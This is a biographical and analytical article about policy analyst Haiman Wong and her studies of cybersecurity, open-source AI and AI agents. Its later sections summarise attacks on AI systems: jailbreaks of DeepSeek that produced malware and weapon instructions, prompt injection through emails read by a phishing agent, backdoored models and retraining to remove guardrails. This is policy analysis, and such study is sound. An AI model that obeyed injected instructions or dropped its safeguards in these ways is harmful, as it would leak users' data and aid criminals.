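# Haiman Wong: career and work in cybersecurity and AI policy

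## Who is Haiman Wong, and how did she come to work on AI security?

Haiman Wong is an American policy analyst who works on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI). She is best known for two studies that the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, D.C., published in 2025. One is about open-source AI (systems that others may freely use, study, change and share), and the other is about AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps with little human input. She joined R Street's Cybersecurity and Emerging Threats team in November 2023 as a resident fellow, a staff researcher who writes studies and speaks for the institute's positions. She had left by July 2026, when her R Street staff page, *Haiman Wong*, listed her as a "Former Resident Fellow".

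The R Street Institute is a nonprofit think tank that argues for free markets and limited government. According to its *About R Street*, former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market think tank, founded it in June 2012. It now has more than 70 staff.

Wong worked in corporate security before moving into policy. Between 2020 and 2023 she worked for two companies, first explaining likely attackers to colleagues and later analysing security data. During the second job she began research at American University on how disputes over internet addresses are settled. Most of the public record of those years comes from Wong herself or R Street, through its staff page and a résumé she filed with the House of Representatives in March 2026. The university research is easier to check because it led to a published article.

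### Education

Wong's first degree is a BA in interdisciplinary studies (communications, legal institutions, economics and government) from American University's School of Public Affairs. She reports that she graduated summa cum laude and was one of 25 students admitted to a three-year scholars' programme in politics, policy and law. There is no record of whether a class there led her to cyber policy.

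Wong got her technical training in her second degree, a master's in data science from the same university, with a concentration in cybersecurity. She then entered the Doctor of Technology programme at Purdue University in Indiana, which the university's *The write stuff* describes as an online programme. She concentrated there in technology leadership and innovation, cybersecurity and emerging technologies, and algorithmic governance.

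It is unclear whether Purdue has awarded Wong's doctorate. Her March 2026 résumé lists it as a degree, without "candidate" or "expected". It gives no date for the doctorate, but it gives none for her other degrees either. POPVOX's *Member Day* (2026), a listing for a House hearing that month, has her as "Dr. Haiman Wong". The R Street Institute's biography still described her as a doctoral candidate in July 2026, but it seems out of date. Apart from the new job title and one verb in the past tense, it matches the version online in November 2025 almost word for word.

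Wong probably had the doctorate by March 2026, but neither her résumé nor the title in the hearing listing is confirmation from Purdue. The title may well have come from her own paperwork, in which case it adds no evidence beyond the résumé.

### Conquest Cyber and Northern Trust

The earliest job on Wong's résumé is cyber risk and intelligence analyst at Conquest Cyber, a cybersecurity company, from July 2020 to February 2021. By her account, she designed a course in cyber threat intelligence and taught it to 12 interns. Cyber threat intelligence means collecting and explaining information about likely attackers so that an organisation can prepare. Much of the rest of the job sounds closer to consulting. She wrote monthly and quarterly service reviews for more than 15 client organisations, and ran a project to standardise due diligence and operations across four offices in the eastern United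 States.

In June 2021 she moved to Northern Trust, a financial-services company based in Chicago, where she held three titles in 21 months. As an analyst, she wrote and presented over 150 threat briefings, mainly for colleagues without a technical background, and managed relationships with four industry intelligence-sharing partners and three intelligence vendors. From June 2022, as an associate, she prepared daily briefings for top executives on state-backed and criminal attackers. She also handled more than 200 requests for information from the firm's technology teams and ran a training programme for five colleagues, including team leads and principals.

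In October 2022 she switched to data science, where her work relied on natural language processing (NLP), the family of computer methods for analysing text. R Street says she used NLP to turn "over a million" security logs into material for incident response, the work of containing an attack and repairing the damage. Wong puts the number at over 1.5 million, which is compatible with R Street's figure and probably just more exact.

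Neither Wong nor R Street describes the procedure, but it can be reconstructed because the general technique is well established and the tools on her résumé fit it. A log is a line that a computer records when something happens on it, such as a sign-in, a blocked connection, or a file being copied somewhere new. A large company's computers produce far more logs than its staff could read.

1. A central system collects the lines. Microsoft Sentinel and Elastic, both on Wong's list, do this.
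2. Software splits each line into fields (time, user, machine, action) and irons out differences in how various products record the same event.
3. NLP deals with whatever is left as free text, such as an error message or an analyst's note. Libraries like NLTK and spaCy break the text into words and pick out names. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, converts a passage into a string of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
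4. With the text in that form, a program can group messages about the same event, or sort them by the type of incident they resemble.
5. The system raises an alert for the responders and, where the response is routine, starts it automatically. Demisto, another tool Wong lists, handles this last part.

It is unknown how much of this Wong built herself, but there was demand for such work. In *Text Mining in Cybersecurity*, Ignaczak, Goldschmidt and colleagues identified 2,196 studies in a search of the field and attributed the need for automation to the growth of data. Northern Trust's *Defending Our Systems Against Cybersecurity Threats and Malicious Activity* gives a sense of what the firm wanted from this work. Its staff look for activity that could get past existing defences, then write new detections so that it triggers an alert next time. But neither Wong nor R Street gives an error rate,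 a count of incidents caught or an estimate of hours saved, and she held the data-science post for only about five months.

### The Internet Governance Lab and the domain-name study

In April 2022 Wong took a second position, as a senior research associate at American University's Internet Governance Lab, specialising in NLP, cybersecurity and emerging technologies. It is unclear if she still holds the post. Her March 2026 résumé lists it as current, but R Street referred to it in the past tense in November 2025.

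Her main publication from the Lab concerns quarrels over domain names. Only one party can hold a given name, such as american.edu, and trouble starts when one person has registered it and another owns a matching trademark. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private nonprofit that coordinates the address system, adopted a procedure for these cases in 1999, the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). The trademark owner files a complaint with one of several approved providers and must prove three things:

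- the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark;
- the holder has no rights or legitimate interests in it;
- the holder registered it, and is using it, in bad faith.

The holder has 20 days to respond. A panel of one or three people then decides, almost always on documents alone, and may order the name cancelled or transferred. A holder who loses can block the order by filing a lawsuit within 10 business days.

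Cogburn, Ochieng and Wong (2023), in *Towards an understanding of global ‘private ordering’ in ICANN*, asked how well this works as "private ordering", meaning rules that private bodies make and enforce without the state. Derrick Cogburn is a professor at American University, whose *Derrick Cogburn, Towards an understanding of global ‘private ordering’ in ICANN* (2024) describes Theodore Ochieng and Wong as his graduate student co-authors. The 2023 article, published online in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that December, covered 75,590 proceedings involving 142,423 domain names over 23 years, compared with 2,166 proceedings in an earlier statistical study by Milton Mueller in 2001.

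The data came from the DNS Research Federation, which scraped decisions from the websites of the four largest providers and arranged them in a table. The federation also paid for the work, according to its *Text mining 23 years of UDRP decisions*. Cogburn and his co-authors used the full set to count outcomes, dates and parties. For the text analysis, they dropped 1,572 cases that lacked a decision or its text and 5,800 that were not in English, which left 68,218.

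They then applied three techniques, each a little more refined than the last. The first, term frequency, counts how often each word occurs, ignoring word order, but words common to every legal decision crowd out the informative ones. The second, TF-IDF, corrects for this by multiplying a word's frequency by an inverse measure of how many documents contain it, which moves distinctive words up the ranking. The words that moved up were mostly brand names, such as Payoneer and Wolfram.

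The third was topic modelling. The software treats each decision as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a collection of words that tend to appear together. It finds the topics without anyone labelling the documents, but the researchers must choose how many. They tried several numbers and settled on 50, which gave coherent topics with little overlap. Some matched concrete abuses such as phishing, counterfeits and "typosquatting" (registering a common misspelling of a brand). Another matched a legal idea, the dismissal of complaints for lack of clear evidence.

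Trademark owners, who bring the complaints, won 90.9% of decided cases and holders won 8.9%, with the rest split. In 68% of cases the holder never answered the complaint. Caseloads grew to a peak of 7,100 in 2022, up 27% from the year before. Panels rely heavily on precedent, and their decisions contain 616,379 citations to 34,818 earlier cases. The average case took 63 days, although filing dates were available for only two of the four providers. Phishing became more prominent in the decisions of 2020 to 2023, which the article links to the COVID-19 pandemic. This measures what panels wrote about, and only indirectly how much phishing took place.

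Trademark owners helped design the procedure and won 91% of cases, which invites the suspicion that they rigged it. Cogburn and colleagues answer that honest domain name holders are more likely than dishonest ones to defend themselves. Trademark owners won 97.35% of cases in which the holder did not respond and 86.28% of those in which the holder did. Cogburn and colleagues also point to doctrines that protect holders, such as a finding of "reverse domain name hijacking" against a complainant who uses the procedure in bad faith to take a name. They judge the system stable, inexpensive and quick, and think its stability outweighs the worry that it is unrepresentative.

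The gap in win rates between silent and contested cases may be larger than the article reports. If 68% of holders default and win 1.65% of the time, an overall win rate of 8.9% implies that holders who respond win about 24% of their cases. The article gives 13%. It also gives 19.5% and 24% for the two main providers separately, which is hard to reconcile with 13% overall. Perhaps the figures count cases differently. Correcting the 13% upwards would help the article's argument, since it would make a defence look more worthwhile.

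The argument is weaker where it assumes that silence suggests guilt. A holder might miss a 20-day deadline because the notice went astray, or because a lawyer costs more than the name is worth. *The Cost of Silence*, by Adjibi, Kleiman and colleagues, also starts from the fact that panels decide most disputes on the complainant's submissions alone, but it sets out to measure how much this disadvantages absent holders. The article's judgment that the process is "quick" is also open to challenge. A separate analysis from the DNS Research Federation, which funded the study, questioned whether a wait of about two months is good enough when someone is actively using a domain for abuse. *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*, another large study of the system, recommends more automation, stronger oversight and clearer compliance rules. None of this undermines the article's counts,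 which are its most durable contribution.

### From text mining to AI policy

The journal received the dispute study in November 2022, a month after Wong became a data scientist at Northern Trust, so for a while she was applying text analysis to security logs in one job and to legal decisions in the other. She reports that at Northern Trust she also ran weekly working sessions that included Microsoft's AI and cybersecurity teams.

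The clearest documented link between this work and AI came later, in January 2025, when *Introduction to the Minitrack on AI Safety, Cybersecurity, and Inclusion* (Ochieng, Cogburn and Wong, 2025) opened a set of sessions on those subjects at the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, with text analytics as the common method. Wong says that she also co-led a tutorial there on using NLP and generative AI to analyse real-world data. One of the datasets consisted of public comments that helped shape the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The tutorial applied much the same methods as the dispute study to AI policy documents. But Wong had already been at R Street for more than a year, so this work cannot explain how she got there.

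Neither Wong's résumé nor her staff page gives her reasons for the move. Her skills progressed from threat briefings for executives, through NLP, to writing about AI security for legislators, but it is an inference that this progression explains the move. She left Northern Trust in March 2023 and started at R Street that November. Her résumé lists only the post at the Lab for the eight months in between.

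## What did Wong do at the R Street Institute?

Wong spent about two and a half years at R Street, writing about how AI changes cybersecurity and what the federal government should do about it. Her main co-authors were Brandon Pugh, who directed the Cybersecurity and Emerging Threats team, and Amy Chang, a senior fellow on it. Wong first wrote about AI as a tool for security staff, then about regulation, and by late 2025 about fraud against consumers. She reports that her main publications were consistently among R Street's ten most-read policy products each month, but only R Street could confirm this.

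### The working group on AI and cybersecurity

R Street set up a working group on AI and cybersecurity in September 2023, two months before Wong arrived. The group was meant to examine how defenders and attackers use AI, review proposed laws, and suggest good practice to policymakers. Its launch notice listed 15 members. Three worked at R Street, three for members or committees of Congress, and three for technology companies, including Google. The rest came from universities, think tanks and a trade association.

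The notice described a plan for a six-month group and did not list Wong. According to her résumé, she co-led a nine-month group with 15 experts. The two accounts are probably compatible. The R Street Institute's page for the group lists seven articles, the last from May 2024. September through May is nine months, and the notice listed 15 members. If the accounts are compatible, Wong became a co-leader after others had chosen the members.

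The first two articles, published in January 2024 as *The Transformative Role of AI in Cybersecurity*, argue that AI is already useful to defenders. Older security software compares files and emails with a list of known threats, so it tends to miss new ones. A machine-learning system learns patterns from large collections of harmful and harmless files, so it can flag threats nobody has catalogued. It can then respond at once, for instance by cutting an infected device off from the network. It can also catch leaks by learning an employee's habits and flagging when a normally cautious person tries to send a lot of data outside the company.

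The second part looks ahead to "digital twins" (virtual copies of a system, such as a power grid, on which defenders can rehearse attacks), software that repairs itself, and faster investigation after a breach. Some of this is speculative. The article claims that a quantum computer could search network logs in seconds where current machines need hours or days, but gives no example of one doing so. It advises policymakers to manage the risks without slowing adoption, since attackers use AI too. Most of Wong's later work takes the same position.

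### Edge devices

In mid-2024 R Street turned to AI on "edge" devices, meaning phones and laptops that run AI themselves instead of sending everything to a data centre. Wong's résumé lists edge computing among her subjects. R Street's *Securing the Future of AI at the Edge* (2024) cited a projection that shipments of AI-capable computers and smartphones would reach 295 million in 2024, up from 29 million in 2023.

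Local processing is faster, can keep personal data on the device, and makes a system less dependent on any single machine. But *Preparing for the Next AI Frontier*, one of two companion commentaries, points out that it also gives attackers more targets.

### Harmonising cybersecurity rules

American companies often answer to several cybersecurity regulators, and banks complain about having to give each one a different kind of report. In July 2023 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked for comments on how to harmonise the rules. *Decoding Organizations’ Responses to U.S. Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Efforts with Data Science* (Chang, Fatima and Wong, 2024) analyses all 86 comments the office received.

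They sorted the respondents into five groups and ran topic modelling, the technique Wong had used on domain-name decisions. They also ran sentiment analysis, in which software scores wording as positive or negative.

| Group | Responses | Negative sentiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trade associations | 35 | 45% |
| Critical infrastructure organisations | 21 | 71% |
| Cybersecurity organisations | 15 | 69% |
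| Consulting firms | 9 | 56% |
| Technology companies | 6 | 17% |

Their main finding was that the government and respondents were pursuing different goals. The Office wanted a common baseline of requirements for every sector, whereas most respondents wanted rules tailored to their own sector and written with industry. Respondents also wanted fewer bodies to report to, and complained that checklist-style rules drew staff away from security work. One respondent proposed that a lead regulator collect a company's documents once and share them with other regulators. Technology companies disagreed about whether federal or state standards should be the starting point.

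Chang and colleagues recommended that the government define harmonisation clearly, ask narrower questions next time, and try to hear from smaller organisations. They also suggested a body to coordinate regulators. The R Street Institute's *Navigating the Complexities of U.S. Cybersecurity Regulation Harmonization* acknowledges that they did not try to work out how to harmonise the rules.

The sentiment scores are the weakest part of the study. The study treats a negative score as a negative attitude to harmonisation, but a company that asked for harmonisation by complaining about duplicate audits could also score negatively. The White House's *We Need to Harmonize Cybersecurity Regulations* (2024), based on the same 86 responses, found that respondents overwhelmingly saw the lack of harmonisation as a problem. The technology figure is also based on only six companies. The finding about crossed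 purposes is more reliable because it depends on what respondents proposed, not on their tone.

Eighteen months later, the Trump administration had delayed a cyber incident reporting rule that might cover 316,000 organisations, and industry was still asking the government to align it with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *Five things to watch in cybersecurity for 2026* (2026).

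### Priorities for the second Trump administration

On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, R Street released a paper by Wong and Pugh for the new administration and the 119th Congress. The paper, *Key Cybersecurity and AI Policy Priorities for Trump’s Second Administration*, contains 17 recommendations, two on harmonising cybersecurity rules and 15 on AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would carry out many of them.

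| Addressed to | Recommendation | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | Define the end goal of harmonisation, and consider shared baselines or reciprocity between regulators | Current rules duplicate and even contradict one another |
| Congress; Department of Government Efficiency | Empower a body such as the Office of the National Cyber Director to pilot common rules; resolve conflicts between agencies | No central body can bring independent regulators to the table |
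| White House, Congress, agencies | Weigh AI's security risks alongside its uses, such as digital twins | Some proposals would have restricted defensive AI by accident |
| White House, Congress, agencies | Build acceptable levels of risk into any AI regulation, and have NIST develop voluntary best practices | Better transparency and oversight |
| White House, Congress | Modernise old government systems | They must support new security updates and standards for responsible use |
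| NIST, CISA | Define what AI security researchers may do | The limits are ambiguous |
| Defense Department, National Security Agency (NSA) | Expand offensive cyber capabilities | To deter attackers and identify them |
| NIST | Set risk-tolerance levels for federal bodies | To guide their use of AI |
| NIST, CISA | Write a voluntary framework for state and local governments | To help them assess AI security and safety |
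| Congress, Energy Department | Expand secure data centres in the United States | To rely less on foreign hardware |
| White House, through NIST and CISA | Set standards for collecting, storing and handling AI training data | To prevent tampering and unauthorised access |
| Congress | Fund partnerships between agencies, industry, academia and the public | To learn how AI performs in practice, including alongside older security tools |
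| NIST | Develop measures of data security, model protection and resistance to attack | To make audits consistent across sectors |
| CISA, FBI, NSA | Use AI-driven cloud security | To detect threats and enforce secure settings |
| CISA, sector agencies | Write AI security frameworks for individual industries | Industries have different needs and weaknesses |
| Congress | Support retraining laws and incentives for employers | To prepare non-technical workers for an AI economy |
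| Federal agencies | Revise hiring rules, speed up clearances and offer better incentives | To recruit and keep technical staff |

None of this would require an AI company to obtain a licence or pass a test before releasing a model, as one would expect from a think tank that favours limited government. It is less clear whether the training-data standards would bind private firms. The paper also does not give costs or rank the items by importance, so it is not much help to a legislator who can pursue only two or three of them.

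The first half criticizes a patchwork of cybersecurity rules, but the second recommends that CISA provide a separate AI framework for each industry, which could create another patchwork. In comments to the White House that March, Pugh and Wong wrote that such frameworks should be practical roadmaps and not "compliance exercises". That would help, as long as regulators did not later treat the voluntary guidance as a requirement.

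One claim also became firmer than the evidence offered for it. According to the working group's January 2024 article, AI could cut incident analysis "from minutes to milliseconds." A year later, Wong and Pugh wrote that AI had "already" done so, but they gave no measurement.

### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. It appeared to rival OpenAI's best reasoning model at a lower cost. Some American commentators called for a ban. Two weeks later, Wong argued against a ban in the R Street Institute's *DeepSeek’s Cybersecurity Failures Expose a Bigger Risk*.

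She acknowledged the security failures. Researchers had found an exposed DeepSeek database that leaked users' chat histories and access keys. Others had bypassed the model's safeguards to obtain malware, phishing templates and instructions for incendiary devices. But she argued that a ban would have little effect on the rest of the world, since the model was already available for download, and would keep American researchers from studying and using it. She preferred Microsoft's approach of putting R1 on its own monitored platform, which the company had done within days. Independent developers could do something similar by running the model on machines with no internet connection.

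This is a good answer to the leak, which came from DeepSeek's own systems and not from the model's parameters. It is a weaker answer to the jailbreaks, because a model on an isolated server can still write malware for whoever controls the server, and a criminal has no reason to adopt Microsoft's safeguards. A better reply to the jailbreaks is that a ban would not stop the criminal either.

Wong's position became slightly more mixed in her March comments with Pugh. The two again preferred secure deployment to "blanket bans", but they also urged the government to explore "necessary restrictions" on foreign models like DeepSeek. Her studies of open-source AI and AI agents followed in April and May.

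The March comments were a response to the administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, which came out on 23 July 2025 with more than 90 policy goals. Wong published her analysis, the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), the next day. Several of the measures she described resemble what she and Pugh had requested:

- **Open models.** They had asked the government to embrace open-source AI. The plan backed open models, left developers free to decide how open to be, and promised to widen researchers' access to computing power.
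- **Data centres.** They had wanted secure data centres on American soil. The plan proposed faster permits and barred technology from foreign adversaries.
- **Security guidance.** They had asked CISA for AI frameworks tailored to each industry. The plan told CISA to add AI risks to its existing playbooks for responding to incidents, which is related but narrower. It also proposed a centre for sharing information about AI threats across critical infrastructure.
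- **Workforce.** They had asked Congress to support retraining. The plan supported retraining too, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents.

Wong's analysis doesn't mention several other requests R Street made in its March comments, including a federal privacy law, legal protection for developers of lower-risk open-source models, clear rules on what AI security researchers may do, and risk-tolerance levels. She covers only selected measures, so the plan may still include them, but an account of what R Street failed to get would have been more informative.

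The overlap is also poor evidence of influence. The comments had praised the administration for policies it was already pursuing, including support for private investment in AI infrastructure, so the two sides agreed on much beforehand. Wong was almost entirely positive about the plan, though her main reservation was that its success would depend on implementation.

### AI-enabled fraud

In October 2025 the R Street Institute published *Protecting Americans from Fraudsters and Scammers in the Age of AI*, by Wong and Caroline Melear, a colleague who writes about finance. Scammers use AI to write convincing emails, forge documents and imitate the voices of people their victims trust. Wong and Melear argue that the same technology also helps defenders. Visa, for example, uses an AI model to give a risk score to each of more than 300 billion transactions a year, based on over 500 features. Investigators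 using AI to trace cryptocurrency have seized more than $225 million linked to investment fraud.

They also credit AI and machine learning at the Treasury with preventing or recovering over $4 billion in a year, but that total covers "fraudulent and improper payments", so it is weak evidence of how well AI protects someone who gets a call from a scammer.

Their proposals concern financial regulation. Banks must file Suspicious Activity Reports with the government when they suspect a crime, and fear of penalties leads them to file too many. They file millions a year, at a cost of $300 to $18,000 per report, and the reports may achieve little. Wong and Melear would sharply reduce the number of reports and create a separate channel for banks, police and companies such as social media platforms to share information about suspected scams in real time, with legal protection for the banks. They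 would also turn the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator they regard as too powerful, into a central place for victims to report scams and seek help. They concede that the bureau could do this and keep its other duties, but reject that option because it would expand the government.

Wong wrote about the subject again in February 2026, this time alone, in *I've Been Scammed, Now What?*, an essay in the journal American Affairs. It opens with a Vietnam veteran in Las Vegas who lost $180,000 to callers promising a sweepstakes prize. To show that scams are common, she cites a Pew survey in which 75% of American adults had experienced an online scam or attack, and FBI figures of 147,127 fraud complaints from people over 60 in 2024, up 46% from the year before. Many victims never report their losses, so the true numbers are probably higher.

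Wong argues that digital technology removed the old limits on fraud. A nineteenth-century con man had to approach his victims one at a time, but scammers can now buy personal data, contact millions of people with a single script, and work from countries where American police cannot reach them. Victims rarely get their money back once it has been moved.

Wong supports two bills in Congress. The TRAPS Act would create a task force of federal agencies and industry representatives to coordinate the response to payment scams. The GUARD Act would let police forces spend existing federal grants on investigators and on tools for tracing money. Neither bill would impose major new duties on companies.

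She opposes making banks reimburse customers who were tricked into authorising a payment. She argues that most scams start on social media or over the phone and involve the bank only at the end. In her view, liability would push banks towards box-ticking and away from prevention, without stopping the earlier stages of the scam.

The obvious objection is that banks have a stronger reason to stop scams if they have to pay for them. Wong's opening example supports this. The veteran withdrew tens of thousands of dollars at a time, and when his daughter asked why nobody had raised the alarm, the credit union replied that the money was his to spend. Wong does not return to the case when she discusses liability. One of her sources for the claim that policymakers misplace responsibility is the American Bankers Association's journal, and banks have an interest in the question. She may still be right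 that phone companies and social media platforms should do more, but that would be a reason for them to share the liability with banks, not to exempt banks from it.

Congress has since taken up some of the same themes. *Fighting Back*, a July 2026 report from the House Financial Services Committee, has chapters on a cohesive system for reporting scams and on better information sharing.

### Departure

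Wong left R Street in 2026, probably between the end of April and late July. Her March résumé lists the job as current, and R Street's *Policy Team* page still listed her as a resident fellow on 30 April. By 26 July, her staff page listed her as a former fellow. The *Policy Team* page may have been out of date, so she may have left a little before 30 April. No public announcement gives the exact date, her reason for leaving or her next job.

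## What do Wong's main studies say about open-source AI and AI agents?

Wong's studies of open-source AI and AI agents came out in April and May 2025. Both are reviews of existing sources, largely news articles, company pages and technical papers. Both rest on the premise that the government can manage the risks with voluntary guidelines and public money for testing, without deciding what developers may release.

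### The open-source AI study

In *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, Wong (2025) uses Meta's Llama 2 as her leading example of open-source AI, though she notes that critics object to its restricted training data and its limits on commercial use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would not call Llama 2 open source, because the model's licence departs from the standard criteria. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, and the weights matter most for security because anyone who has them can run the model privately and retrain it.

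Wong supports openness mainly because it lets more people take part in AI development. Universities and small firms can build on a published model without paying to train their own, and a larger community can test it and suggest improvements. Open resources also help companies build closed products. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, helped make OpenAI's GPT-3 possible. Wong adds that openness makes the country less reliant on a few large technology companies.

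The case for closed development is that a company can decide who uses its model, maintain its quality and earn back the cost of research. Wong cites a November 2024 report that the best open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months. But outsiders cannot easily check a closed model for bias, and its flaws may stay hidden for longer because fewer people are looking for them. Open projects often have nobody in charge, so they can be slow to respond to an attack.

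Her main example of an attack doesn't fit the open-versus-closed framing very well. In the "ShadowRay" campaign, which came to light in March 2024, attackers used a flaw in Ray, an open-source framework for running AI software, to steal credentials and control servers. Wong lists OpenAI, whose leading models were closed, among the companies exposed, so shared software needs securing whether or not the model running on it is open.

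### Three middle ways

Wong thinks few people want AI to be entirely open or entirely closed, so she assesses three "hybrid" approaches.

| Approach | How it works | Wong's example | A weakness she identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Users apply for the model and accept a licence that bans harmful uses | Meta's Llama | Enforcing the licence takes a lot of work, and bad actors can still get through |
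| Tiered access | Everyone gets basic features; payment or a partnership unlocks better ones | ChatGPT, with free, $20 and $200-a-month versions | Poorer researchers lose out, while criminals can pay |
| Federated learning | Many devices help train a shared model, sending back updates but not their raw data | Google's Gboard phone keyboard | A malicious participant can send corrupted updates |

Only controlled access is a real compromise between open and closed AI models. No ChatGPT plan includes the model weights, even at $200 a month. Federated learning protects the training data but doesn't determine who may download the finished model.

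Controlled access also does not reliably prevent prohibited uses. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Once someone has a copy, the developer has few practical ways to enforce the terms. The middle ground between open and closed models is therefore narrower than Wong's study suggests.

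### The three policy proposals, and how they would apply

The study makes three proposals to the government:

1. **Guidelines.** The White House would tell NIST, CISA and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to write voluntary guidelines, scaled to a model's potential impact and use. They could include a checklist of tests to run before release, but no formal approval.
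2. **Validation.** Congress would fund partnerships between government, companies and universities to develop ways of checking that open models are safe and reliable. It would also consider tax incentives for startups that do this work.
3. **Liability shields.** Congress would consider protecting developers from legal claims when third parties misuse their models, with broad protection for lower-risk projects.

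Wong mentions educational tools as a lower-risk case and energy-grid management as a higher-risk one. An example of the first would be a small company releasing a maths tutor for schools, and an example of the second would be an electricity utility using an open-weight model to help balance supply and demand.

The tutor's developer would get a light checklist and could use the publicly funded testing tools. If a student got the tutor to write abusive messages, the shield would probably protect the developer from a lawsuit. The grid model would warrant more security and testing, though Wong doesn't specify which tests. The utility could skip them unless another rule required them. The grid model's developer would presumably get a narrower shield or none, but Wong describes only the protection for lower-risk models.

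The scheme gets harder to apply if the school and the utility download the same general-purpose model, and its developer cannot know at release where it will be used. If the tier depends on the model, the developer could lose its protection for every classroom use because one utility chose to use it. Basing the tier on each use would instead make the developer's legal exposure depend on strangers' choices. The study ties the protection to both "projects and applications" and doesn't specify who would assign the tier, or whether someone who modifies the model inherits the protection.

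Wong also doesn't say whether developers must do anything to qualify for the legal protection. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, offers a more complete version, in which developers are protected if they follow good practice in safety testing, transparency and release. Wong could have made following her own guidelines the condition, which would have given companies a reason to follow them while keeping them voluntary.

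The validation proposal has similar gaps. It doesn't specify a pass mark, a budget, what should happen to a model that fails, or whether a modified copy needs a new test. The last omission matters because, as Özcan and colleagues note, even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, and standard evaluations often miss the change.

Wong also recommends technical measures, including a tamper-resistant record of who changed a model and guardrails that adapt to new kinds of misuse. The record would help honest users avoid doctored copies, but the guardrails would be less useful because a criminal with the weights could retrain the model to remove them.

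R Street published a two-page follow-up, *Open-Source AI in America*, in July 2025. It names Wong only as the contact, but a news article reproduced on R Street's website identifies her as the author. The paper repeats the April proposals and takes a harder line on China. It describes Chinese open-source AI as a calculated attempt to embed the country's technology and values in the world's digital infrastructure, and cites new models from Baidu, Huawei and the social media platform Rednote. The recommendations barely address this threat, because voluntary American guidelines might make American models more trustworthy but would not bind Chinese developers.

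### The AI agents study

*The Rise of AI Agents* (Wong and Saade, 2025) shifts the focus from who can obtain a model to what happens when a model can act. Tiffany Saade was then a master's student at Stanford working on AI and cyber threats. Wong's March 2026 résumé lists the study without naming Saade.

The study divides an agent into four layers: perception, reasoning, action and memory. One of its examples is Microsoft's Security Copilot, which can sort phishing alerts. An agent doing that job for a company would pass through the layers roughly as follows:

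1. **Perception.** An employee reports a suspicious email, and the agent collects the text, the sender's address and any links. An attacker may have disguised the message so that the agent misreads it. The underlying model may also contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes it misbehave when it meets a particular trigger.
2. **Reasoning.** A language model compares the email with known scams and the employee's usual correspondence, then judges whether it is phishing. Faulty software underneath the model can corrupt that judgement. An attacker can also send many test messages to learn what the agent lets through.
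3. **Action.** The agent quarantines the email, blocks the sender or alerts a colleague. In a "prompt injection" attack, the email contains text that the agent mistakes for instructions, perhaps to forward private data. The damage is worse if the agent has more access than it needs.
4. **Memory.** The agent stores its verdict and uses it in later cases. If the verdict was wrong, it may wave through similar emails for months. It may also keep personal information for longer than the law allows.

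The study's discussion of the memory layer is its most useful contribution here. An ordinary filter can repeat a mistake, but an agent that learns from its own decisions can also use that mistake to guide later decisions. Deleting the original email would not remove what the agent had learned from it.

In practice, a single attack can involve more than one layer. Wong and Saade discuss prompt injection under action, where the harm occurs, but in this example the malicious text arrives through perception. A company that followed the diagram too literally might guard the agent's outputs and neglect its inputs.

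One of the study's examples is also inaccurate. The security firm HiddenLayer found a weakness in a file-conversion service on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that let attackers hijack models and send malicious changes to other people's projects. Wong and Saade instead describe attackers impersonating a chatbot to ask for bomb-making instructions, which doesn't involve tampering with a model.

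### What agents might do for defenders

Wong and Saade expect AI agents to help security teams in three ways. Agents can look for weaknesses continuously, while older methods rely on periodic scans. They can respond to an intrusion at once, for example by isolating an infected machine. They can also take over routine work from security teams, which are short of more than 4 million people worldwide, according to a World Economic Forum figure in the study.

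The best evidence is for finding software flaws. In late 2024, Google said its agent had discovered a previously unknown, exploitable vulnerability in widely used software. The evidence for saving labour is weaker. The study reports that security centres using AI assistants improved their false-positive rates by up to 70% and saved more than 40 hours of manual sorting a week, but both figures come from a single VentureBeat article, and the study gives no baseline or number of centres. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government has since begun exploring frontier models for its own cyber defence, which may produce better evidence.

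### Recommendations for agents

The study recommends that the White House have NIST, the Department of Labor and industry regulators write voluntary guidelines for each sector. These would help an organisation decide when an agent may act alone, when a person must approve its decisions, and who is responsible if it fails. The study also recommends that CISA expand the sharing of anonymised incident reports and test results, and that Congress fund research into problems that affect multiple companies, such as corrupted memory and unexpected behaviour among several agents.

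Developers would give each agent an identifier, like a serial number, linked to a record of its history. Organisations would write down what the agent is for and what it may access. They would then introduce it in stages, starting in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), with a way to undo each step.

For the phishing agent, this could mean starting with old emails whose correct labels are known. Next, it would recommend verdicts for a human analyst to approve. After that stage, it would quarantine messages itself but never have permission to delete them permanently. If it started blocking invoices from a real supplier, the company could restore the emails, return the agent to the previous stage and use the log to find the cause.

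This advice is sensible and much more practical than the corresponding parts of the open-source study. A security manager could act on it without waiting for Congress. The agent study is vaguer about responsibility. It recommends that organisations decide who answers for an agent's failures, but an internal policy cannot determine what the company owes a customer whose data the agent leaked.

### Are voluntary measures enough?

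Wong argues for flexibility partly because AI changes quickly and heavy legal duties burden small developers most. The open-source study cites the NTIA's conclusion in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to justify broad limits on open weights. Wong and Saade add that companies already have strong incentives to secure their own products. Both studies reflect a concern that the United States will lose its lead to China.

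The case for binding rules starts from the fact that nobody can recall published weights. De Gregorio explains that a company running a closed model can limit how often someone uses it, watch for suspicious requests and cut off an abuser, but these usual protections stop working when the abuser runs the model on a private computer.

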